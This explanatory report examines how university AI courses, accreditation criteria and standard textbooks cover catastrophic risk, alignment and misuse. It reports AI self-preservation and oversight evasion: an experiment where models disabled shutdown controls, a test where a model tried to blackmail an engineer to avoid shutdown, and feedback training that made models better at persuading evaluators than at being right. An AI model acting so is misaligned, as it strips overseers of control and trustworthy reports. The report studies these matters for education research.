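# How AI and machine learning curricula shape practitioners' views on catastrophic risk

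## How a course could change what AI practitioners believe about risk

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn the work from university courses, textbooks, research groups, online lectures and colleagues. Most of that teaching concerns how to make systems perform well. Some of it also covers what could go wrong, from a biased hiring tool to deaths on a very large scale, and courses differ in how much of this they include. That raises a question about education: does what practitioners learn affect what they believe about catastrophic risk from AI, and do those beliefs affect how they and their profession work? A practitioner, in this sense, is anyone who researches, builds or deploys machine learning systems for a living, in a university or a company. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly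 all leading systems use it.)

### Routes into the field

Unlike medicine, machine learning has no general licence to practise, and people enter it by several routes. Many practitioners start with a degree in computer science, statistics, mathematics or engineering. Such a degree often includes a core course, meaning a general AI or machine learning course that most students in the programme take. A doctorate adds several years in a research group, where a student may learn as much from the supervisor's choice of problems as from any syllabus. Others teach themselves from free lecture recordings, online certificate courses and public code. Many software engineers learn at work when their employer starts using a model, picking up what they need from documentation and colleagues.

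Who controls the content matters on each route. A university can change its degree requirements, but this won't reach people who have already graduated or who learned on the job. An employer can train all its staff, but it will probably teach what they need to work on its products.

### Catastrophic risk, misuse and alignment

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, for example from a biological weapon, or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

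Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The weapons case is one example, but most misuse is far from catastrophic. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers, for instance, already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It can fail without any ill will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, a goal that fitted every training example but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

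The kind of error that lost the coin would matter much more in a far more capable system. According to the report, people could lose control of such a system only if it had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

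### Two ideas from the safety literature

Two technical terms come up whenever researchers ask how well practitioners know the arguments about catastrophic risk.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the idea in 2012.

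Researchers disagree about how much follows from the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last supports a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad points out that money would help most people reach their goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds some truth in it but thinks it may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

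*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also provides some direct evidence. It gave ten AI models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to save a training run before a cost-control system shut it down. It could export its work and ask for an extension, or it could disable the shutdown controls. Across 1,680 runs, the models took shortcuts of this kind 5.1% of the time, and two of the ten models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The behaviour was uncommon overall, and the researchers caution that a shortcut does not by itself show strategic planning against people.

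Two courses could cover the same topic and leave students with opposite views, which complicates research on curricula. For example, one lecturer might present instrumental convergence as a settled result, while another might set Thorstad's objections as the main reading.

The other term, scalable oversight, refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the problem arises when a system acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. The reviewer may then approve work that is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

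One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Another is to split a hard task into parts that people can check and then combine their verdicts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers both and finds it unclear whether they would work for open-ended research, where there is often no clear right answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. A student who learns about scalable oversight is therefore studying an open research problem and will have few finished tools to use in a job.

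### Ethics teaching and safety teaching

AI ethics teaching covers bias, privacy, fairness, accountability and social effects, and may or may not include catastrophic risk. A syllabus described as "responsible AI" may leave out catastrophic risk entirely. A safety course, meaning one whose main subject is AI safety, is usually an elective.

The two kinds of teaching draw on separate research communities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, and that safety research focused at first on alignment while ethics research focused on principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats them as distinct intellectual traditions and argues for shared research programmes and venues.

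In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much AI ethics and AI safety research engage with each other. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, and used a language model, with human checks, to classify how each paper dealt with the other field. About 95% did not engage with it substantially. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. Few papers rejected the other field outright, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so.

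These are counts of papers, not courses. But lecturers choose readings from the literature they know, so the divide probably exists in courses too. A student on an ethics course might hear nothing about loss of control, or encounter it only as something to criticise.

AI ethics and AI safety still overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. If no one can explain a model, an ethics class might ask what explanation would let a rejected job applicant contest its decision, while a safety class might ask whether engineers can look inside it to monitor and control its behaviour. Both also ask whose values a system should follow, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields meet most directly on this question.

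### From syllabus to safety culture

For teaching to change how a profession handles catastrophic risk, five things have to happen in order:

1. Lecturers and textbooks teach the content.
2. Students take the course.
3. The students' beliefs about risk change.
4. Their conduct at work changes.
5. The profession's safety culture changes, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how it treats danger in daily work.

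Any step between offering a course and changing a student's beliefs can fail. For example, a core machine learning course might schedule a lecture on risk for the final week, but the lecturer might fall behind and drop it to finish the exam material. Anyone who read only the syllabus would think the topic had been taught.

Hanna's department also offers a safety course, but she never enrols because it clashes with the computer vision class she needs for her thesis. The students who do enrol may have already been worried about AI. If so, any difference between their opinions and hers would be weak evidence of the course's effect.

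Teaching students about AI risk does not necessarily make them more concerned about it. A student might learn the argument for instrumental convergence well enough to reproduce it in an exam, then read a sceptical reply and find it more convincing. She would know more than before but worry no more, and perhaps less. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who is right about the risk.

A student might also finish the course convinced, then take a job ranking products for an online shop, where her new beliefs have almost nothing to do with her work. If she instead joins a company that trains large models, she might see a strange test result a few days before a release, mention it in a group chat, get no answer and go back to her own deadline.

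Finally, suppose she insists, and her team delays the release to investigate. This is a change in conduct, and it is valuable if the result was a warning. But she is one engineer on one team, and if she leaves and the next engineer lets such results pass, the company's culture has not changed.

The nuclear industry has thought about that last step for longer than the AI industry has. On 26 April 1986, a test at unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. People were already using the term when INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that "nuclear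 plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance" and that this attention takes priority over everything else. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records that by 2016 the IAEA had broadened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

The 1991 definition has two parts, a framework that management is responsible for and the way staff at every level respond to it. The IAEA report lists six elements of attention to safety: awareness, knowledge, commitment, motivation, supervision and responsibility. Training comes under knowledge. A university could supply some knowledge and some awareness, but the other four elements depend mostly on what happens at work. The advisory group expected everyone in the industry to say they already did all this, so it asked for visible signs of the culture, such as how an organisation audits itself and what it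 rewards.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the IAEA's later review, gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about teaching. The first report had relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. The review still criticised them but shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and weak regulation. It described a staff "untutored" in the findings of safety analysis, which seems like a gap that better instruction could fill.

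Yet specialists already had some of the missing knowledge. In 1983, at another plant, Ignalina, they had seen that inserting the control rods, which were meant to shut the reactor down, could under certain conditions briefly increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. No one corrected the design or made sure that the operators understood. The regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production. The IAEA review concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear organisations of the time, and that the dedication a good safety culture needs comes primarily from managers' attitudes.

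### Three views of the problem

People who study or work in AI disagree about which link matters most. Some think practitioners have had too little exposure to safety ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, suggests that sceptics may doubt the risk more because they are unfamiliar with the alignment literature than because they disagree with its premises.

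Others hold that practitioners know enough and reasonably rank other harms above catastrophic risk. Thorstad examines the leading arguments that AI will seek power in detail and rejects them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite some ethics scholars who argue that focusing on future existential threats obscures the harm AI systems already do.

Others think employers' incentives matter more than beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Engineers on the same project work to the same release date whether or not they fear catastrophe.

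These views lead to different expectations about a new course. If the problem is lack of exposure, the course should raise concern among the people who take it. If informed practitioners weigh the harms differently, the course may leave their concern unchanged or lower it. If incentives dominate, the course could change many people's views without changing what they do at work.

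## What degree rules and core courses require

A student can earn a computer science degree that satisfies the main US guidelines and accreditation rules without attending a class on catastrophic risk. These rules set only a minimum, and lecturers can teach more. Researchers collect and compare course syllabi to find out what lecturers teach, and this evidence is useful but easy to misread.

### The CS2023 guidelines

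The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, published its first guidelines for computer science degrees in 1968 and has revised them every few years since, more recently with the IEEE Computer Society. The two societies produced the latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* by Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024), usually called CS2023, with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Universities can choose whether to follow it.

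ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines three levels of topic in CS2023. Every computer science graduate must know the CS Core topics. Knowledge area (KA) Core topics are for students who go deeper into one area, and the rest are optional. The CS Core totals 270 hours of teaching, including 12 on AI.

| AI topic | CS Core hours | KA Core hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | 1 |
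| Search | 2 | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |

In the three core hours on applications and societal impact, lecturers should cover at least one application of AI in a field such as medicine, then image generators and language models, including their shortcomings, and then societal impact in general. The last part covers six topics: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, sustainability, and a combined topic of human autonomy, oversight, regulation and law. If a lecturer gave each part an hour and divided the last hour evenly, each of the six topics would get ten minutes.

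The AI chapter does not mention alignment, misuse or catastrophic risk. Among the core topics, human autonomy and oversight is the closest to these. Autonomous weapons appear only in the optional material on robotics. One learning outcome is to describe how generative models fail and how this could "affect their use in an application", so the failure it covers is a product that works badly.

A lecturer could easily use some of the technical topics to introduce alignment. One core topic is how to deal with "underspecified or ill-posed problems". The coin-collecting agent had such a problem, because its training examples fitted two different goals. The optional machine learning list includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from how they behave. But a lecturer could also teach both topics thoroughly without mentioning risk.

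CS2023 also has a separate area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession, with 18 core hours, more than AI gets. The ethics area's eleven units include privacy, intellectual property, sustainability, the history of computing and computer crime. None has AI safety in its title, though a lecturer could raise the subject under social context or professional ethics.

The way the task force chose core topics may partly explain the gap. It wanted to keep the core small, and it ran seventy surveys in which 182 educators judged whether every graduate must know each topic. Experts disagree so much about catastrophic risk that it would probably do poorly in these surveys.

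ACM's *AI Version Gamma* (2023), a September 2023 draft, gave societal impact two of the 11 core hours for AI. The final version added one more core hour, for societal impact. The draft also gave the document an expected life of ten years, a long time in this field. Kumar and colleagues tell lecturers to keep up with new advances and consider whether to teach them, which leaves each lecturer to decide whether to teach alignment.

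The guidelines also outline model courses. The AI course spends four of its 38 hours on applications and societal impact, the machine learning course four of 44, and the robotics course three of 42. Kumar and colleagues would like lecturers to spread this material through the technical classes instead of saving it for one session. For example, a class on decision trees could apply the method to land use and then discuss the social and environmental consequences.

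Amruth Kumar, the first-named author, thinks that teaching ethics to every student could change how companies behave. In IT Brew's interview *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024), Kumar concedes that one person can't change the culture of a company with 200 programmers. But Kumar argues that if all 200 are thinking about ethical issues, the company is more likely to address them than if it has a single chief ethics officer who comes in "after the fact". This is a conjecture about safety culture, and no measured effect supports it. If it is right, an hour of ethics in a core course does more good than an hour in an elective, because the core course reaches nearly every student.

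### ABET's accreditation criteria

Accreditation has more force than guidelines for departments that want it. ABET, a US-based accreditor, reviews computing degrees that apply to it. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which covers reviews in 2026–27, requires that graduates be able to make informed judgements "based on legal and ethical principles" and that the curriculum include security, privacy, and the "local and global impacts of computing solutions". The additional criteria for computer science degrees list subjects such as algorithms, programming languages and operating systems, but not AI. A department could therefore keep its accreditation without teaching AI or its risks.

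Broad wording like this doesn't guarantee much teaching. Pisan's *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) compares two versions of an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell. The entry for ethics in the 2023 version reads "An ABET outcome, in practice nominal".

ABET has also been developing separate criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. The version it released for comment in October 2025 requires at least 42 semester credit hours of AI coursework. The last of its seven fundamental topics, "Ethics and responsible AI", is listed without further detail. According to CSAB (2026), the lead society for computing degrees within ABET, the computing commission approved the new criteria in July 2026. A final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria were to take effect in autumn 2027.

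ABET is more specific about danger in other subjects than in the AI proposal. Its chemical engineering criteria name hazards. Its cybersecurity criteria require "adversarial thinking", and graduates must be able to keep operations going "in the presence of risks and threats". The corresponding outcome in the AI proposal is the ability to design and implement AI-based solutions to complex problems. The proposal leaves readers to infer danger from the word "responsible".

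CSAB (2026) reports a proposal to add the responsible use of AI to the topics required in every accredited computing degree, with a final decision due in autumn 2027. This might lead departments to teach about the misuse of AI, but a department might also meet the requirement with a class on when students may use a chatbot for their programming. CSAB also announced general changes that took effect in autumn 2026, but these concern programme objectives and student projects and don't mention AI.

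### How a syllabus audit works

Since the rules leave so much to lecturers, researchers examine syllabi. In an audit, they choose a set of universities or courses, collect the syllabi they can find, label (or "code") what each one covers, and count the labels. Their choices along the way can greatly change the result.

The percentage of courses that cover AI ethics depends on which courses are counted. It will be small if every computing course is included, because courses on databases and computer networks have no particular reason to discuss it, and 100% if only courses with "ethics" in the title are included. Neither figure is the share of core AI courses that cover ethics.

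Results also depend on how researchers categorize syllabus topics. If a machine learning syllabus lists "robustness and safety", a researcher with a category called "AI safety" will count it. But the class may have been about image classifiers that fail in fog, which a researcher looking for loss of human control would not count.

Some researchers build their categories from the syllabi as they read, so a topic that never becomes a category was probably rare. Others choose their categories in advance and may not have looked for a topic that is missing from their results.

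Researchers also have to decide how much attention to a topic counts as coverage. One course may mention privacy once in a list of topics, while another spends a week on it and sets an exam question. Many audits count both as coverage and, if the syllabus is detailed enough, report the number of sessions separately.

A syllabus doesn't show what the lecturer said or who attended. Public syllabi are also a skewed sample, since lecturers who are proud of their materials are more likely to post them. And if a lecturer follows the advice in CS2023 and spreads ethics through the technical classes, the list of weekly topics may not mention it.

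### What the audits found

Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) conducted an unusually large audit of courses for *AI Ethics Education in India*. They searched the websites of the top 100 engineering institutions in a national ranking for syllabi in AI, computer science and related subjects, and tried individual lecturers' web pages when that failed. They found 3,395 courses. Two researchers then read the syllabi as they stood in June 2025. Where a course did not mention AI ethics by name, they checked its learning outcomes for themes such as fairness, privacy, or the safety and security of intelligent systems.

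The study found substantive AI ethics content in 75 courses, or 2.21% of those reviewed. About 45 of the 75 covered it in one session, 15 in two, and ten in a week of three to five sessions. Only about five were entirely about AI ethics. More than 90% of the 75 listed no reading specific to ethics, relying on standard AI and machine learning textbooks, and none documented an assessment on the subject.

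The 2.21% figure understates how often AI courses include ethics, because the 3,395 courses cover computing in general. Mittal and colleagues do not give the share for AI courses alone. The 75 courses came from 22 universities, and fewer than half of the 100 institutions had published their curricula on their own websites. The researchers call their totals a preliminary snapshot and do not claim that the sample is representative. The session counts are more informative, because they show that even courses that included ethics gave it very little time.

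The audit also reports which topics the 75 courses covered. A course could fall under several headings.

| Topic | Share of the 75 courses |
|---|---|
| Privacy, law and the handling of data | 42% |
| Policy and who is accountable | 32% |
| Ethical theories and how to reason with them | 24% |
| How people and AI systems work together | 24% |
| Bias and fairness in algorithms | 18% |
| AI safety and robustness | 16% |
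| Concerns specific to generative AI | 11% |
| Social impact and justice | 8% |

Mittal and colleagues had no category for catastrophic risk. "AI safety and robustness", which applied to 12 courses, meant reliability, resistance to adversarial inputs, secure behaviour, safe reinforcement learning and emerging risks from language models. The generative AI heading applied to eight courses and included "value misalignment" alongside misinformation and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Together the two headings cover at most 20 of the 3,395 courses, and some or all of those may never have reached catastrophic risk. Mittal and colleagues were aware of the subject, since their literature review mentions a safety test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, and a policy report that warned of existential threats. They drew their topics from the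 syllabi, so the lack of a heading is weak evidence that few courses taught it.

Complaints about thin coverage predate this audit. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard published two studies in 2020, one of technology ethics syllabi and one of the role of ethics in AI education. Mittal and colleagues cite the second for the observation that lecturers often leave ethics to the end of a course or include it only "if time permits". Both studies covered ethics teaching in general, so they provide useful background but little evidence of how much students heard about catastrophic risk.

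*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examines 24 ethics course syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 US institutions. The researchers used a language model rather than human markers to score each syllabus against 20 criteria, prompting it to take four roles, including instructor and head of department. The scores varied with the role. The model also overcounted the syllabi when asked to find general trends, so the researchers checked its counts by hand.

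The criteria covered inclusive teaching and fairness, with items such as the variety of assessments and the accessibility of readings. A course's score on this rubric therefore doesn't show how much time it spent on loss of control. The most common themes in the courses were ethics, fairness and social impact. Andrews and colleagues list robustness and governance among the themes of graduate and undergraduate courses, but not catastrophic risk.

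In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) asked whether courses connect the harms they discuss to how AI systems work. They have so far mapped in depth six of the 16 courses that met their criteria. All six covered harms such as bias, privacy loss, misinformation, surveillance, job displacement and gaps in accountability. This was guaranteed, because the study included only courses that dealt with AI's effects on society. They did not report catastrophic risk among the harms covered.

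Among the six courses studied, those with a lot of technical detail tended to explain harms clearly but said less about governance and communication. Those with more social criticism often discussed harms at length without fully explaining what in the system produced them. Courses built around cases or projects connected the two best. Six courses are far too few to generalise from, but the same split could easily affect teaching on catastrophic risk. A student might learn that AI could escape human control without learning which training choices make that more likely, or study reinforcement learning in detail without considering what happens when the reward is wrong.

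None of these studies counted classes on catastrophic risk, so the share of core courses that teach it is unknown. This is partly because of how courses were sampled. Zare and colleagues found some of theirs through Fiesler's public collection of technology ethics syllabi. Researchers who study ethics teaching tend to look for the subjects that ethics courses cover, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper counts show that ethics research rarely engages with safety research. A useful audit would start from core AI and machine learning courses and record fairness, misuse, alignment and loss of control separately.

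### A core course that begins with paperclips

At least one core course does cover the subject, and starts with it. In spring 2026, 46 students took the redesigned introductory AI course at Bothell, which leads to the university's advanced machine learning courses. Most of the ten-week course was conventional. Students used Berkeley's well-known Pac-Man projects to write programs that search for routes, play against opponents and learn from rewards.

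The first assignment, though, was to play *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017. The player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The player starts by clicking a button, but soon buys machines, invests money and adds computing power, because each leads to more paperclips. The player also wins people's trust, partly with gifts such as a cure for cancer, and eventually uses that trust to take control from them. By the end, the player has turned the whole universe into paperclips.

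Students recorded their milestones in a shared spreadsheet and wrote a reflection of two to three pages. Pisan gave them five prompts, each of which asked them to connect an idea to what they had just done:

1. Instrumental convergence, and how the player's subgoals changed during the game.
2. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
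3. The alignment problem and specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose.
4. The "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough, and what this implies for human oversight.
5. Whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its goal can be evil, or whether its designers are responsible.

The game makes the first idea easy to grasp. Without being told to, the player starts wanting money and computing power after noticing that more of both means faster paperclip production. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, AI agents would reason the same way. The game conveys the third idea similarly. "Make paperclips" sounds harmless, and the player follows the instruction exactly.

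The game is very weak evidence about real AI systems, because Lantz wrote the rules. It gives weight only to the player's one goal, which leaves no room for Thorstad's objection that people who want money also care about other things. Students are prompted to link each concept to the game, and only the last prompt sets up a disagreement. A lecturer who wanted students to weigh the thesis could add a sixth prompt on how the game would change if the player also valued human lives.

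Pisan makes no claims about what students learned and reports no before-and-after measure of their views on risk. Students had to write the reflections in their own voice, but Pisan admits that a language model can imitate a student's voice.

The course also had three in-class ethics exercises, on lecturers' use of AI, students' use of AI, and grading. None was about catastrophic risk. Attendance fell from 44 to 39 to 36. Google's Gemini wrote the exercises from Pisan's instructions and cited three outside sources. Pisan later checked the sources, and all three failed the check.

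This course would be hard to audit. A researcher who counted class sessions on alignment or loss of control would probably record none, since the paperclip assignment was homework. They would also find several weeks set aside for building a language model from scratch, but could not tell that Pisan used those classes for team projects when time ran short. The syllabus also listed Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook in the field, but the course used projects, exercises and Pisan's own materials instead.

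## What the standard textbooks say about risk

Lecturers without their own material on risk can rely on the textbook, as most of the lecturers in Mittal and colleagues' Indian audit did when they taught ethics. What students learn about catastrophic risk then depends partly on which textbook the lecturer chose, and textbooks differ widely in how they cover it.

### Six textbooks compared

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* covers the whole field, from search to robotics. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how programs learn from rewards. Amii, the Canadian institute where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, calls it the standard textbook on the subject.

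The other four cover machine learning in general or deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They are Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016), Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021), Bishop and Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024) and Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023). Prince wrote the last chapter of his book with the philosopher Travis LaCroix, and that chapter is also available separately as LaCroix and Prince's *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023).

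| Textbook | Main passages on safety, alignment or misuse | Exercises on them |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 4th (Global) edition | Sections 1.5 (p. 49) and 15.7 (p. 543), chapter 28 (pp. 1032–1062) | On a website, not in the book |
| Sutton and Barto, 2nd edition | Sections 17.4 (p. 469) and 17.6 (p. 475) | None in that chapter |
| Prince | Section 1.4 (p. 12), chapter 21 (pp. 420–435) | Five discussion problems |
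| Murphy, 2021 draft | Section 1.6.3 (p. 28) | None in that chapter |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | No chapter | – |
| Bishop and Bishop | No chapter | – |

Among the standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig's has covered risk the longest. The first edition, in 1995, had a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded. By the third edition, the chapter on philosophy included a section on the ethics and risks of AI, which listed the end of the human race among the possible results. The exercises included comparing the threats from AI with those from nuclear and biological technology.

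The fourth edition, from 2020, went further by changing how the book defines AI. Earlier editions described AI as building systems that pursue an objective their designers supply. In the fourth, Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the system knows the objective. They added a section on machines that are unsure what people want and put "safety" in the title of the philosophy chapter. Its ethics pages also cover autonomous weapons, surveillance, bias and jobs. Pearson, the publisher, still listed the fourth edition in May 2026.

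Of the six textbooks, Prince's devotes the largest share of its pages to these subjects, about 19 of 435. In a paragraph on existential risk in the first chapter, Prince warns that people might be unable to control systems more capable than themselves. In the last chapter, LaCroix and Prince treat the loss function, the formula a program minimises during training, as a proxy for what people want. They call it a failure of outer alignment when the proxy is wrong, and a failure of inner alignment when the proxy is right but the trained system pursues something else, as the coin-collecting agent did. They also cover misuse, including fraud and military AI. They say they want to "start conversations", and the discussion problems suit that aim.

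Sutton and Barto leave risk to the last four pages of their textbook. They acknowledge warnings that AI threatens "even humanity itself", and they agree with part of the reasoning. An agent that learns from reward can find ways to get it that are "undesirable, or even dangerous", and it may also do damage while learning, because it has to try things to find out what works. But they are fairly optimistic, because engineers have long managed automatic controls that could fail catastrophically, such as those in aircraft and chemical plants, and they think researchers can adapt those methods.

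People who fear loss of control would dispute that comparison. A system that could plan around its operators would be harder to control than an autopilot, which has no model of the engineers who can switch it off. Sutton and Barto don't discuss such a system.

Murphy's treatment is direct but takes up less than a page, under the heading "Caveats". Murphy warns that a loss function may leave out things people care about, calls this the alignment problem, and cites Russell's work on it. The chapters on probability begin on the next page. Each of the next ten chapters ends with exercises, but this first chapter has none, so students never have to apply the warning.

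The other two books have no chapter on ethics, safety or misuse. This is poor evidence of what their authors think about risk. Bengio, who co-wrote *Deep Learning*, is now the first-named author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Which chapters students read

A textbook chapter reaches students only if an instructor assigns it and they read it, and a table of contents can't show whether either happened. Even a book on the syllabus may go unused, as Russell and Norvig's did at Bothell.

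Students are more likely to miss these chapters because they come late in the books, and lecturers drop the last part of a course when they run out of time. Russell and Norvig's is the second to last of 29, and Prince's and Sutton and Barto's come at the end. In their preface, Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten chapters as the core of a one-semester course, with other material added according to taste. For a broader course on AI or machine learning, they suggest starting with the first chapter, part of the second and the third. Only a two-semester course would have time for the whole book, including the pages on safety.

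Students on the shorter courses would still learn something about badly chosen goals, because the third chapter has a section on rewards. One of its exercises describes a robot that gets one point for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise. The robot doesn't improve, and the student has to explain why. It earns the same point whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the designer has not rewarded speed. This is a small alignment problem, though a student could solve it without connecting it to danger.

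Readers may skip a textbook's final chapters, but nearly all of them read the part that defines learning. The way the subject is framed there could matter more than any later discussion of safety.

### The objective as a given

Most machine learning textbooks define learning as making a quantity called expected loss as small as possible:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

Here x is an input, such as a medical scan, y is the correct answer and f(x) is the program's answer. L is the loss, a number for how bad a given mistake is. E means the average over all the cases the program might meet. Since nobody has all those cases, the program minimises the average over N training examples instead:

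R̂(f) = (1/N) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_N, f(x_N))]

Statisticians call a model's expected loss over the data distribution its "risk" and its average loss on the training data its "empirical risk". Murphy's textbook has sections on both. Searching the standard textbooks for "risk" would return many hits, most of them unrelated to danger.

In a typical exercise, the student is given L and finds the f that minimises it. Someone else has already decided what counts as a mistake and how much each mistake matters. For the medical scan, that meant deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour. The mathematics works for any number, so the student can finish the exercise without thinking about that choice.

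Textbooks do teach that a loss can stand in for something else. Murphy has a section on surrogate losses, which replace the number of wrong answers with a smoother function that is easier to minimise. The student already has a formula for the number of wrong answers, whereas in alignment the loss has to stand in for what people want, which nobody has written down as a formula.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that giving a machine a fixed objective is dangerous. If the objective is slightly wrong, the machine will pursue the wrong thing, and a more capable machine will pursue it more effectively. The machine will also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or correcting the mistake, because either would keep it from achieving its objective (an example of instrumental convergence). In his view, choosing objectives more carefully isn't enough, because people will never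 manage to write down everything they care about.

LaCroix and Prince's example of a bad proxy is rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the designer wants to win games and has two possible policies, or ways of playing. The Hunter captures an average of 12 pieces per game but wins only 30% of its games, while the Planner captures 8 and wins 60%. With one point per capture, the Hunter scores 12 and the Planner 8, so training favours the Hunter even though it wins half as often.

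The obvious fix is to add a bonus for winning. The table shows the average reward per game for two bonus sizes. It includes a third policy, the Super-hunter, which takes all 15 pieces other than the king but wins only 30% of its games.

| Policy | Games won | Captures only | Plus 10 points for a win | Plus 20 points for a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 30% | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Planner | 60% | 8 | 14 | 20 |
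| Super-hunter | 30% | 15 | 18 | 21 |

A bonus of 10 points isn't enough, because the Hunter still beats the Planner by 15 to 14. With a bonus of 20, the Planner wins by 20 to 18, and the designer might think the problem is solved. But further training with the same reward produces the Super-hunter, which scores 21. The reward ranked the policies correctly only until the program became better at collecting it, which is why Russell expects the problem to get worse as systems improve.

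In chess, rewarding the program only for winning solves the problem completely, and Sutton and Barto recommend it. But an untrained program rarely wins, so it gets almost no feedback and learns slowly, which is why designers are tempted to reward captures. Sutton and Barto suggest instead giving the program an initial estimate of how good each position is and leaving the reward alone. This is safer because the program can correct the estimate from experience if it overrates captures, whereas it would never correct a reward.

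Rewarding a win works in chess because winning is clearly defined. Sutton and Barto point out that a household robot's task has no such definition of success. They write that in practice designers often find a reward by trial and error, watching what the agent does, adjusting the reward and trying again. This is reasonable when a failure is visible and does little harm. It is much less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic, and Sutton and Barto call careful reward design essential where people can't check an agent's actions or easily interrupt it.

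Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. His example is a robot that could book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. The robot thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If it books at once, the average value is +10. But it could also tell her the plan and let her switch it off if she objects. There is a 40% chance that the booking is bad for her, in which case she switches the robot off and the value is 0. There is a 60% chance that it is good for her, with an average value of +30. So the expected value of asking is:

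0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

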